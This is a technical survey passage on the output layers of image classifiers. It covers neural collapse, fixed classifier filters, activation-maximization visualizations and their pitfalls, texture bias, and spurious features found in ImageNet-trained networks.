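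Their explanation concerns the sum of all the filters. The centred class means add up to zero, so filters that match them must too. Under SGD, each image's updates to the filters add up to zero, so only weight decay changes the sum, shrinking it exponentially to zero. Adam rescales the updates, so they no longer cancel out. In a simplified model, the sum still eventually goes to zero if weight decay is part of the gradient and the step size falls to zero, but it settles at a positive value if weight decay is applied separately.

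Part of AdamW's mismatch may therefore come from a vector that all the filters share, which makes them less similar to the class means without changing the predicted probabilities.

In these runs, stronger weight decay also brought networks closer to collapse, and little collapse occurred without it. Two runs with almost the same final loss ended with clearly different degrees of collapse because they used different amounts of momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that the filters match the class means. The runs used small networks and small images, so the results for AdamW may not hold for networks trained on ImageNet.

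Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, found that training with ordinary cross-entropy falls well short of collapse when there are many classes. They estimated that the class means differed in 8.6 of a possible 9 independent directions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but in 57.1 of a possible 99 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs. Features within a class also varied in many directions, about 22 for CIFAR-10 and 96 for CIFAR-100. These within-class figures are weaker evidence against collapse than they look, because the measure ignores the size of the variation and would not change if a class shrank equally in all directions.

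Koromilas and colleagues blame unconstrained vector lengths, because a network can lower the loss by lengthening its vectors instead of improving their angles. Scaling features and filters to length 1 removes this option and turns the class score into a cosine multiplied by a constant. They tested an existing loss that does this, NormFace, and two new ones that also compare each filter with all the images in a training batch. One of these, NONL, leaves out the other images of the filter's own class, because including them would push those images away from the filter.

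With NONL, the class means for CIFAR-100 differed in all 99 directions, and the average squared distance between an image's features and its class's filter was 0.01, compared with 0.83 under cross-entropy. Accuracy on ImageNet improved much less, from 75.4% with cross-entropy to between 76.4% and 76.7% with the three losses. A network can evidently recognize its classes almost as well when its filters only roughly match the class means.

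Unequal class sizes also disturb the geometry. If a few classes have most of the training images, a rare class's filter is often pushed away from common classes and seldom pulled towards its own images. The filters of rare classes may end up pointing in nearly the same direction, a failure called minority collapse. *Space Alignment Matters* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2025) found that filters and class means also become misaligned. Adding a penalty for this misalignment raised accuracy on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, and rewarding misalignment lowered it, which suggests that alignment itself helps when class sizes are unequal.

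### What a collapsed filter leaves out

If zebra features collapse completely, images of a zebra in profile, a zebra's head and a distant herd all have the same feature vector. The output unit can then separate zebras from horses perfectly, but neither the unit nor the features it receives contain information about how zebra images vary.

Hui and colleagues illustrate the loss with ten kinds of picture sorted into two broad classes of five, such as animals and objects. If the features of all pictures in each class collapse onto a single point, a classifier that uses those features can identify the right kind at most 20% of the time, because five kinds share each point.

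In a milder version of this test, they trained a ResNet-18 to separate four kinds of animal from four kinds of vehicle, saved copies at several stages, and retrained each copy to name all eight kinds. Copies with more collapsed features were less accurate after retraining, even though retraining could change every layer.

Koromilas and colleagues report an apparently opposite result. After training on ImageNet, they fixed the features and fitted new output layers for eight other image collections. Average accuracy was 70.7% with features from NONL and 67.0% with those from cross-entropy. The results are compatible because the tasks differ. Collapse removes distinctions within the training classes, and a network needs those distinctions to divide animals into cats and frogs. Many of the new collections may instead depend on distinctions between ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Koromilas and colleagues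 list the division of broad classes into finer ones as a possible weakness.

Fully collapsed filters also don't reflect the similarities people see between classes. In the even arrangement, every pair of classes is equally far apart, so a tiger shark's filter is no closer to a hammerhead's than to a teapot's.

All these measures describe training images, and new images fit the pattern less closely. Hui and colleagues trained three kinds of network on five small image collections until the networks made no errors on the training images. The spread within classes became much smaller for training images than for test images, where it never became negligible. When they increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 images to 50,000, the test images clustered more tightly and the training images less tightly. They argue that perfect collapse on new images is unrealistic. If every new image landed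 on the mean of its correct class regardless of how many images the network had trained on, ten training images would be enough for the best possible classifier.

The discoverers of collapse gave a less stark account in an AIhub interview, *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), saying that they do see collapse on test data, but at a much slower rate. Papyan and colleagues had also found that the network's decisions on test images increasingly agreed with the nearest-mean rule. Both findings can hold because an image can be nearer to one class mean than to any other and still be far from it. The output unit's score therefore varies widely within a class for new photographs, even if it is nearly constant on the training photographs.

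### Filters chosen before training

A network can classify images accurately without learning its class filters, so what it learns about a class need not be in that class's filter. In *Fix your classifier*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018) chose the filters at random, made them perpendicular and equal in length, and kept them fixed throughout training. They scaled each feature vector to length 1, and the output layer learned only its biases and one number that multiplied all the scores. A 50-layer ResNet with these filters labelled 75.3% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, the same as the published figure for that network with learned filters.

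In a network with fixed final-layer filters, the filter for "tiger shark" is unrelated to sharks before training. Training cannot move the filter, so it changes the layers below until photographs of tiger sharks produce features that point along it. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) reports that networks with fixed, evenly spread filters show the same shrinkage within classes, and the same accuracy, as networks with learned filters. The experiments used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. With 1,000 classes, the angles between evenly spread filters are within 0.06 degrees of perpendicular.

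Later tests gave less uniform results. *Do We Need Fully Connected Output Layers in Convolutional Networks?* (Qian, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) used perpendicular filters, and *Guiding Neural Collapse* (Markou, Ajanthan and Gould, 2024) used evenly spread ones. The table shows the percentage of new images that the networks labelled correctly.

| Experiment | Network and images | Learned filters | Fixed filters |
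|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffer and colleagues | DenseNet-169, ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.0 |
| Hoffer and colleagues | ShuffleNet, ImageNet | 65.9 | 65.4 |
| Qian and colleagues | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.8 | 66.5 |
| Qian and colleagues | ResNet-18, 512 ImageNet classes | 77.9 | 77.3 |
| Markou and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60.0 | 61.5 |
| Markou and colleagues | VGG-13, CIFAR-10 | 90.3 | 72.5 |

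ResNet-18's loss of 3.3 points with 1,000 classes probably has to do with its 512 features, which allow at most 512 perpendicular filters. With 512 classes, the loss was only 0.6 points. But Hoffer and colleagues saw no loss on ImageNet with networks that had 512 and 256 features. The experiments also differ in that Qian and colleagues did not scale the features and compared their own 1,000-class network with a ready-made one.

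The large drop for VGG-13 reflects unstable training, since accuracy over five runs ranged from 56.9% to 90.5%. Markou and colleagues also tried a compromise in which the filters stay evenly spread but rotate at every step to fit the current class means as closely as possible. VGG-13 reached 91.0% with this method. The difficulty was evidently that the fixed filters point in arbitrary directions, so the features must do all the rotating needed to align with them. On ImageNet the rotating filters reached 65.4% after 200 epochs, but learned filters reach about the same accuracy with longer training, so rotation mainly sped up training.

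Qian and colleagues removed the output layer from ResNet-18 and used the average of each of the last 512 response maps as the score for one class. Accuracy on 512 classes was 77.6%, 0.3 points below the network with learned filters. This design tied each of the last convolutional units to a label, which made them class units. The result shows that convolutional layers can produce such units when trained to, but not that they do so in an ordinary network.

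*Leveraging Intermediate Neural Collapse with Simplex ETFs for Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses fixed, evenly spread weights in late hidden layers too, again without loss of accuracy, as long as the layers below already separate the classes. Most of what an image classifier learns about a class must therefore be in the layers that produce the features. A filter has meaning only in relation to those features, and its weights could be random numbers.

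Learned filters may still help when classes are related. Hoffer and colleagues also fixed the output weights of a language model, where each "class" is a word. Random weights worked poorly, and weights that already reflected similarities between words worked much better, though still somewhat worse than learned ones. Koromilas and colleagues found a similar drawback for images when they tested a network with fixed, evenly spread filters. It matched ordinary training on ImageNet, at 75.4%, but its features did much worse on the eight other collections, averaging 54.6% against 67.0%. On photographs of car models, accuracy was 9.8% against 25.9%. The fixed-filter method also used a different loss, so the fixed filters may not account for the whole difference.

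## The image that excites an output unit most

An output unit's filter is a list of weights on features that seldom have names, so the weights alone reveal little about what the unit responds to. Researchers can instead search for an image that maximizes the unit's score, a technique called activation maximization. The result may look like a photograph of the class or like coloured noise, depending largely on which images the search can produce.

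### Changing pixels instead of weights

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied activation maximization to the output units of a network much like AlexNet. For each class *c*, they looked for the image *I* with the highest value of

*S*<sub>c</sub>(*I*) − λ‖*I*‖²,

where *S*<sub>c</sub>(*I*) is the class score, ‖*I*‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large values.

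Training calculates how the loss changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights. Here the weights stay frozen, and the same kind of calculation shows how the score changes with each pixel. Each step of this gradient ascent replaces the image *I* with

*I* + ε(∂*S*<sub>c</sub>/∂*I* − 2λ*I*),

where ε is the step size. Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros. Their network had trained on photographs with the average photograph subtracted, so they added that average back at the end.

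If the network had only one layer, the score would be **w** · *I* + *b*, and the best image would be **w**/(2λ), a scaled copy of the filter. Without the penalty there would be no best image, because more contrast would always raise the score. In a deep network the score is a nonlinear function of the pixels, and gradient ascent finds only a local optimum.

Simonyan and colleagues maximized the score because a search can also raise the softmax probability by lowering the scores of other classes. When they tried maximizing the probability, the pictures were less clear. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, suggest another reason for the poor results. The gradient of the probability is

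∂*p*<sub>c</sub>/∂*I* = *p*<sub>c</sub>(∂*z*<sub>c</sub>/∂*I* − Σ<sub>k</sub> *p*<sub>k</sub> ∂*z*<sub>k</sub>/∂*I*),

where *z*<sub>c</sub> is again the class score. With 1,000 classes, *p*<sub>c</sub> may be about 0.001 at the start, which makes the first steps tiny. Maximizing the logarithm of the probability removes the factor *p*<sub>c</sub> and keeps the comparison with other classes.

That comparison affects what the picture shows. An image that maximizes the score for hartebeest, an antelope, may excite the unit for impala even more. The score also includes any arbitrary amount that all the classes share. In the invented zebra example, the shift set the zebra unit's weights to zero, which would leave that unit with no preferred image. Maximizing the probability instead avoids this problem, but the pictures may be harder to read. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing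 the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, tried this on pairs of similar classes, such as Indian and African elephants, and obtained distinctive patterns that they could not yet fully interpret.

### The sea snake that did not look like one

Simonyan and colleagues say their pictures show "the notion of a class" that the network has memorized. Chollet (2016), in *How convolutional neural networks see the world*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar search on VGG-16. The network labelled one of his images a sea snake with 99.9% confidence, but it looked nothing like one. His magpie image resembled a magpie only in local texture, with feathers and perhaps a beak or two.

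Chollet concluded that classifying magpies accurately does not mean a network understands what a magpie looks like. In his view, such networks learn a hierarchy of filters and a probabilistic mapping from combinations of filters to arbitrary labels. A note on the post now calls it very outdated and points to newer code.

The sea snake image proves that the unit can respond strongly to something other than a sea snake, so the unit is not specific to its class across all possible images, but it doesn't show how the unit responds to photographs of sea snakes. An input to VGG-16 consists of 150,528 numbers, and only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations look like photographs. Training used only photographs, so it never penalized high scores for patterns that do not occur in them. Chollet's published code maximizes the probability without keeping the search near natural images.

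A search can also start from a photograph, such as one of a school bus, and change it only slightly to make a network label it "ostrich". The resulting image reveals a weakness in the network but doesn't show what the network has learned about how ostriches look.

The search also favours noise. *How neural networks build up their understanding of images* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) attributes part of this to pooling and to filters that skip pixels, both of which create fine repeating patterns in the gradient. If the search runs long enough, some of what the unit detects tends to appear, but the fine patterns dominate.

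Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) tentatively offer a further explanation in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. In the first layer of their networks, the five edge filters for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five finest. Later layers may need larger weights on the fine filters to make use of them, and those weights would enlarge the part of the gradient that comes through these filters.

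### Keeping the search near natural images

Restricting the search while leaving the network unchanged can show whether the fault lies in the search. Researchers call such a restriction an image prior. Yosinski and colleagues combined four simple priors when searching for images on a network nearly identical to AlexNet. Between gradient steps, they could shrink all pixel values, blur the image, erase faint pixels, or erase pixels that contributed little to the score. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four combinations that complemented each other.

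The pictures became much more recognizable. Yosinski and colleagues report that a person could guess the class from a set of them in nearly every case. The beetle pictures had coherent structure spanning more than 100 pixels in an image 227 pixels wide. They argue that earlier priors had been too weak, and that a network's weights may to some extent encode a jaguar's four legs as well as its spots.

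The arrangement of the beetle's parts in these images is good evidence that output units respond to more than local texture. Blurring and erasing add no information about beetles, so the arrangement must come from the network. The evidence is weaker because the researchers chose the settings and pictures for how easy they were to interpret.

Even with such priors, a picture for "bell pepper" often shows several pieces of pepper scattered across the image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune leave open whether the network has learned the whole pepper or only distinctive details such as shiny green skin. The search method may be a cause here too, since adjusting pixels separately makes it easier to add another patch of skin than to assemble a complete pepper.

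### Letting another network draw the picture

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a second network, a generator, to produce the images. The generator turns a code of 4,096 numbers, one for each unit in fc6, into an image. They trained it to reconstruct real photographs and their features from the photographs' fc6 activations. They also trained it to produce images that another network, itself trained to tell generated images from real ones, would classify as real.

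The search then changes the code instead of the pixels. If *G*(**y**) is the image that the generator draws from code **y**, the search maximizes

*S*<sub>c</sub>(*G*(**y**)) − λ‖**y**‖.

The gradient passes from the class score back through the classifier, the image and the generator to the code, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. The researchers also kept each number in the code within a range based on real photographs. The resulting images had natural colours and often showed one complete object. Generators that used codes from convolutional layers tended to repeat fragments, perhaps because each number in such a code affects only a small part of the image.

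Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, expressed these searches in a common framework. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image given a class is proportional to *p*(*I*) *p*(*c* | *I*), where *p*(*I*) is how plausible the image is as a photograph and *p*(*c* | *I*) is the classifier's probability. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the step

*I* → *I* + ε<sub>1</sub> ∂log *p*(*I*)/∂*I* + ε<sub>2</sub> ∂log *p*(*c* | *I*)/∂*I* + noise.

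The ε<sub>1</sub> term pulls the image towards typical photographs, and the ε<sub>2</sub> term pulls it towards the class. Chollet in effect set ε<sub>1</sub> to zero, treating all images as equally plausible.

In the version that produced the best images, the researchers again searched over the generator's codes. To estimate the pull towards typical codes, they turned each code into an image, ran that image through the classifier to get a new code, and compared the two codes. They set ε<sub>1</sub> to only 0.00001 and ε<sub>2</sub> to 1, but every image still had to come from the generator.

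### Does the realism come from the generator?

Unlike a blur, a generator trained on ImageNet photographs contains information about what animals and objects look like, so it could add details that the output unit does not need. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested this by training three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. The altered classes contained photographs cut into quarters and reassembled in random order for the first classifier, photographs with their colour channels swapped for the second, and blurred photographs for the third.

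With the same generator as before, the pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out details, while those for the ordinary classes often remained coherent. The generator evidently does not make every picture look realistic, and the classifier can control large-scale structure, colour and sharpness. The test does not show whether the classifier also controls finer details. If an output unit responds equally to beetles with any number of legs, the generator may still draw six because the beetles in its training photographs had six.

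Picture quality also depends on how well the generator matches the classifier. The generator had learned to invert the features of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, and its pictures were best for CaffeNet's units. They were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet, although both networks classify images more accurately. The quality of a picture is therefore a poor guide to how well a network has learned a class. The researchers note that the greater depth of the newer networks may also have hindered the search.

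Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune later acknowledged that a powerful prior increases the risk of misleading pictures, because it may be unclear whether a detail comes from the prior, the classifier or both. Olah and colleagues made the same objection.

### What people recognize in the pictures

Researchers had mostly relied on their own judgement of how recognizable these pictures are, but Gale and colleagues asked volunteers. They used *Plug & Play Generative Networks* to make 100 images for each of 3,299 AlexNet units, and showed each unit's images together in a 10 by 10 panel. At least five people looked at each panel and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. If so, they gave it a simple name, such as "fish" rather than "goldfish".

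The researchers analysed the names only for units where at least 80% of people had answered yes. They compared these names with the class of the photograph that most excited the unit. For output units, this comparison shows whether people named the unit's own class.

| Layer | Units shown | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Names that matched the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 256 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
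| fc6 | 2,048 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| fc8 (output) | 995 | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

The 95.4% applies only to the output units that passed the 80% threshold, so people agreed on an object and named it correctly for roughly 57% of all the output units shown. The matching was also lenient: "drink" counted as correct for the eggnog unit, though it would have been correct for a beer unit too. The result shows that people could recognise the broad kind of object in many pictures, but not that they could tell one class from the most similar ones.

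Training ties every output unit to a class, but even with a strong generator, about 41% of these units did not produce pictures in which people consistently saw a common object. This helps settle the question raised by Chollet's images, because it shows that an unrecognizable picture is weak evidence that a unit lacks a class.

The difference between layers is also evidence against the objection that the generator alone makes images look like objects. The same generator and settings produced all the pictures, so if that were true, the pictures for fc6 should have looked like objects about as often as those for the output layer. Instead, people said yes more than three times as often for output units. Most units in fc6 evidently do not respond best to a single nameable object, although a few produced consistent pictures, including one unit whose pictures people described as green peppers or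 apples.

### Several kinds of picture for one unit

A photograph of a grocery store may show a storefront, a cashier or a row of apples, and the same output unit has to respond to all of them. A single best image cannot show this range. In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) describe the pictures from Simonyan and colleagues' method as composites, with parts of differently styled objects all over the image.

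To separate the styles, Wei and colleagues repeated the search with random halves of the units in fc6 and fc7 switched off, so that only the remaining units could pass the gradient back to the image. Different halves produced objects in different poses, species, layouts or sizes, while changing the random starting image had less effect. The score for one class can therefore rise through many groups of hidden units.

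Position in the image matters for some classes. When Wei and colleagues restricted the search to part of the 6 by 6 grid of responses below fc6, it produced dog heads for the terrier unit whichever part they used, but for the monastery unit it produced domes at the top, windows in the middle and doors at the bottom.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, separated the styles by starting the search from different images. For each class, they took the fc7 feature vectors of about 1,300 training photographs, reduced each vector to two numbers and sorted the photographs into ten clusters. They then averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and used each average as a starting image.

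The pictures for the bell pepper unit showed red, yellow and green peppers, alone and in groups. Those for the movie theater unit showed rows of seats inside and facades by day and night. Some pictures for "grocery store" looked like rows of produce, and the network labelled one of them "custard apple" and another "fig", with "grocery store" second in both cases. This matches the training photographs, some of which show little but fruit.

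The method always divides the photographs into ten clusters, so these pictures do not show how many styles a unit has. Some of their variety comes directly from the photographs used as starting points.

The variety of the training photographs can also explain why some pictures show only texture. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues noticed that their generator drew patches of fur for some dog classes instead of a standing dog. They counted how many training photographs showed the whole object in a standard pose. The share was 4% for Irish terriers, 3% for tabby cats and 2% for school buses. It was higher for table lamps (31%) and bramblings (49%), whose generated pictures usually showed the complete object.

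They then moved the standard views from five classes into new classes, evened out the numbers of images and trained a new network. The unit for standard views of Irish terriers now produced standing dogs, and the one for school buses produced whole buses with wheels and windows. The other units still produced patches and partial views. A picture of fur may therefore reflect a class full of close-ups rather than a network that can't represent a whole dog. The same could be true of Chollet's magpie, but nobody has repeated this experiment with VGG-16 and magpies.

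Images made by maximization alone also resemble the highest-scoring examples of a class more than its typical ones. For the cardoon, a thistle-like plant, the earlier generator method nearly always produced a close-up against a green background, much like the nine training photographs with the highest scores. Randomly chosen cardoon photographs were far more varied. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* produced a wider range of images, closer to that of the random photographs.

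### Newer tests and methods

Even pictures that look right may be misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered GoogLeNet so that its output units produced misleading pictures but responded almost normally to photographs. They replaced each unit with a small circuit containing a detector that was 99.49% accurate at distinguishing photographs from images made by a search. The new "feather" unit copied the original feather unit when shown a photograph, but copied a different unit, such as one for donuts, when shown an image made by a search. As a result, a search for the best feather image ended with a donut.

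When the researchers did this to the whole output layer, the network's accuracy on validation photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could even make the Mona Lisa appear as the units' best image. Ordinary training is unlikely to create such a circuit, but the experiment shows that a unit's best image need not reveal how the unit responds to photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues then examined unaltered networks. If a picture for "cat" explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same units in the layers before the output as photographs of cats do. They found that the network processed the pictures and the photographs largely along different paths. Even when a picture is recognizable, the unit may therefore rely on different features in photographs. A unit may also have learned its class even though its picture is unrecognizable. They also proved mathematically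 that such pictures can guarantee reliable conclusions only when researchers already know a great deal about the network.

In response to such problems, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer's *VITAL* (2025) matches activations to those of real photographs instead of maximizing an output unit's activation. They record the activations that random photographs of the unit's class produce in several earlier layers, then adjust a new image until its activations in those layers have a similar distribution.

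To compare distributions, the method sorts the values in each response map. Suppose a map of the new image has the values (0, 9, 1, 2) and the same map for a photograph has (5, 0, 0, 1). The method assigns the photograph's largest value to the position where the new image has its largest, and so on in descending order. The target for the new image becomes (0, 5, 0, 1), which discourages the exaggerated response of 9. The target fixes how much of each feature appears, but not where. This may be one reason the method, like the others tested, has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

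Görgün and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet, a DenseNet, a newer convolutional network called ConvNeXt and two vision transformers. In their measurements and user studies, its pictures were easier to understand than those of earlier methods. For class units, however, the basic method uses only the label and the earlier layers, so the picture would be the same if the output unit's weights were random. The picture shows which features the network extracts from photographs of the class, but not which of them the output unit uses. Görgün and colleagues also tried a version that uses the output weights, by weighting each activation by its relevance to the class score.

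## Whether an output unit tracks the object or what accompanies it

The argument that output units respond to an object's usual surroundings, and not only to the object, has four premises:

- Training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it belongs to the object.
- In the training photographs, backgrounds, companions and textures predict the label.
- Output units give positive weight to those features.
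- Those features can raise a class score enough to change the network's answer.

### What training rewards

Training adjusts an output unit's weights using whole feature vectors, so a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder strengthens the hummingbird unit's weights for both the bird and the feeder. Photographs of similar classes reduce the weights for the features they contain, so a feature of the surroundings tends to keep a positive weight only if it is more common with the class than with the most similar classes.

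An object's surroundings help distinguish some sets of classes more than others. According to *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* (2026), grass or sky is often enough to tell cars from airplanes when there are ten classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, an output layer needs features of the objects themselves, such as wheels and wings, presumably because many of the classes appear against similar backgrounds.

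ImageNet images still contain many things besides the labeled object that predict the label. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) found that their networks often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background. Anglers usually hold the fish up for photos, so the fingers reliably predict the label.

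Activation maximization gave an early hint that networks learn what accompanies an object. In 2015, Google Research's *Inceptionism* showed images that a network had produced for "dumbbell", and every dumbbell came with a weightlifter's arm. The researchers suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Arms therefore probably raised the dumbbell score, but the images don't show whether the network would label an arm alone as a dumbbell or miss a dumbbell on a rack.

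Newer networks also respond to what accompanies an object. *UNBOX* (2026), which describes in words what a classifier associates with each class, reports that scenes of typing activated the "space bar" class in vision transformers whether or not the key was visible. For "daisy", a classifier focused on the background vegetation instead of the flower.

### Small patches and textures

Brendel and Bethge also tested how much of an object a network needs to classify it. They changed a 50-layer ResNet so that it scored each small patch of a photograph separately and averaged the scores, ignoring where the patches were. The network's five most probable labels included the correct one for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs with patches 33 pixels wide, and for 80.5% with patches 17 pixels wide. The second figure is about the same as AlexNet's. The photographs were 224 pixels wide, so each patch could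 contain only a fragment of most objects.

Some of these fragments misled the networks. They identified book jackets by the text on the cover, which also led them to confuse book jackets with T-shirts and websites. However, they largely ignored the forest behind a deer, so a network that uses small patches doesn't necessarily rely on the background.

The experiment shows that local fragments can be enough for classification, but it doesn't show that ordinary networks rely on them alone. VGG-16 came close to relying on them alone. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when Brendel and Bethge turned photographs into textures that scrambled the objects' overall shape. Distant parts of an image interacted little in their effect on its scores, but they interacted more in deeper, more accurate networks.

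In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) copied the style of one image onto another to make pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks sorted the pictures into 16 broad categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

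The preference for texture comes partly from the training photographs. Repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting meant that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images classified by shape 81% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, against 76.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs. Training on both kinds of image, then on ordinary photographs alone, raised accuracy to 76.7%.

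Later work has cast doubt on the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the added texture also covers the background, which gives it more area than the shape. People answered by clicking on icons that showed object outlines. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted images did. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found that the test did not show a clear preference for shape in OpenCLIP models, which learn to match images with text, even though other evidence suggests these models rely more on shape.

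Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of information at a time. They cut photographs into a 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, smoothed away fine texture, or removed colour. The table shows the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

| Viewer | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
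| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 did fairly well on images shuffled in pieces about 75 pixels wide but failed on most images when the pieces were half that width. It evidently relied more on the shapes of parts than on fine texture, and did not need the parts to be in the right places. Newer training made the same network much less sensitive to shuffling, and CLIP, which learns from both images and text, came close to human performance. Some of the improvement may come from training on images altered in similar ways. Shuffling also creates artificial edges.

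Texture differs from the other cues because it can belong to the object. A unit that responds to elephant skin tracks elephants, although it does not represent the whole animal. Fingers and feeders only accompany the object, and finding out whether an output unit relies on them requires examining the features it uses.

### Labelling the strongest features of a class

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, had people judge the features that contribute most to each class score. They call a feature core if it responds to part of the object, and spurious if it responds to something that merely tends to appear with it. Their procedure had four steps:

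1. They took a ResNet-50 trained to resist small manipulations of its input, because the units of such networks are easier to interpret. For each class, they averaged the feature vectors of the training images that the network assigned to it.
2. They multiplied each average activation by the output unit's weight for that feature and kept the five features with the largest products.
3. For each feature, they showed five workers the five images of the class that most excited it, with heatmaps and versions of the images altered to excite it further. The majority decided whether it responded to the main object, or to a separate object or the background.
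4. They collected the 65 training images of the class that most excited the feature, and used its response maps to mark the relevant region in each.

The workers judged 160 of 1,160 features spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. The researchers had chosen many of these classes for their unusually high or low accuracy, but a follow-up, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), covered all 1,000 classes, with five features per class. It found 630 spurious features out of 5,000, spread over 357 classes. In 15 classes, all five were spurious. The third premise is therefore true of many classes, though about 87% of the strongest features belonged to the object.

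An ordinary ResNet-50 recognized 95.4% of the photographs in the class "drake", a male duck, but it depended more on spurious features, such as water, than on core features, such as the bird's head. Singla and Feizi added faint random noise to the region for one feature at a time. Accuracy fell by at least 41.5% when the noise covered any of the spurious regions, and by at most 4.6% when it covered any of the core regions.

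Noise in a large area of water might do more damage than noise on a small head, but the researchers found similar trends when they made the total amount of noise roughly equal. Drakes are an extreme case. Across all classes, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise in core regions as in spurious ones.

The list of top features is less reliable than these tests. Adding the same vector to every class's weights would change the products, and perhaps the top five, without changing any prediction. A single unit may also respond to different things in different classes, since the network has only 2,048 features for 1,000 classes.

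### Splitting a class score into components

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for combinations of features instead of single ones. They also set a stricter standard, calling a spurious feature harmful only if it can make the classifier predict the class when the object is absent.

For class *c*, let **u** be the list of products *w*<sub>cj</sub>*h*<sub>j</sub> that the output unit adds up, and let **ū** be the average of that list over the class's training images. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions **v**<sub>1</sub>, **v**<sub>2</sub> and so on, each of length 1, along which the lists vary most from one image to another. The contribution of direction *l* to the score is

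α<sub>l</sub> = (sum of the entries of **v**<sub>l</sub>) × ((**u** − **ū**) · **v**<sub>l</sub>),

and the contributions of all the directions, plus a constant, add up exactly to the class score.

In an invented example with two features and no bias, the products of feature and weight average (4, 1) for hummingbird photographs and are (3, 5) for one photograph. Its score is 8, which is 3 above the average. Its products differ from the average by (−1, 4), and the projections of this difference onto the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) are 2.6 and −3.2. Each direction's contribution to the score is its projection times the sum of its entries. The contributions are 1.4 × 2.6 = 3.64 and 0.2 × (−3.2) = −0.64, which add up to 3. If (0.6, 0.8) turns out to represent a feeder, the feeder accounts for 3.64 of the score.

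To find out what each direction represents, Neuhaus and colleagues again used a ResNet-50 trained to resist manipulation. For each class, they took the 128 directions with the most variation and, starting from plain grey, made an image that maximized each direction's contribution. They kept the ten directions whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. A researcher marked a direction as spurious if its image mainly showed something other than the class object, its five strongest training images consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the object. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

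For "hummingbird", one direction produced an image of a bird feeder with no bird. A feeder was visible in 15% of the hummingbird training photographs and partly visible in another 15%. The researchers then searched a separate collection of 9 million photographs for images that scored highly on this direction but contained no hummingbird. Many showed red flowers, which feeders imitate, so the researchers also searched Flickr for feeders. Four networks labelled photographs of empty feeders, and of bees on a feeder, as "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

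Test accuracy would not reveal this problem, because the test photographs labeled "hummingbird" do contain hummingbirds. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore built Spurious ImageNet, a collection of 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features, none of which show the class object. They measured how often a network assigns a higher class probability to a photograph of the object than to one of these photographs. A score of 1 means always, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

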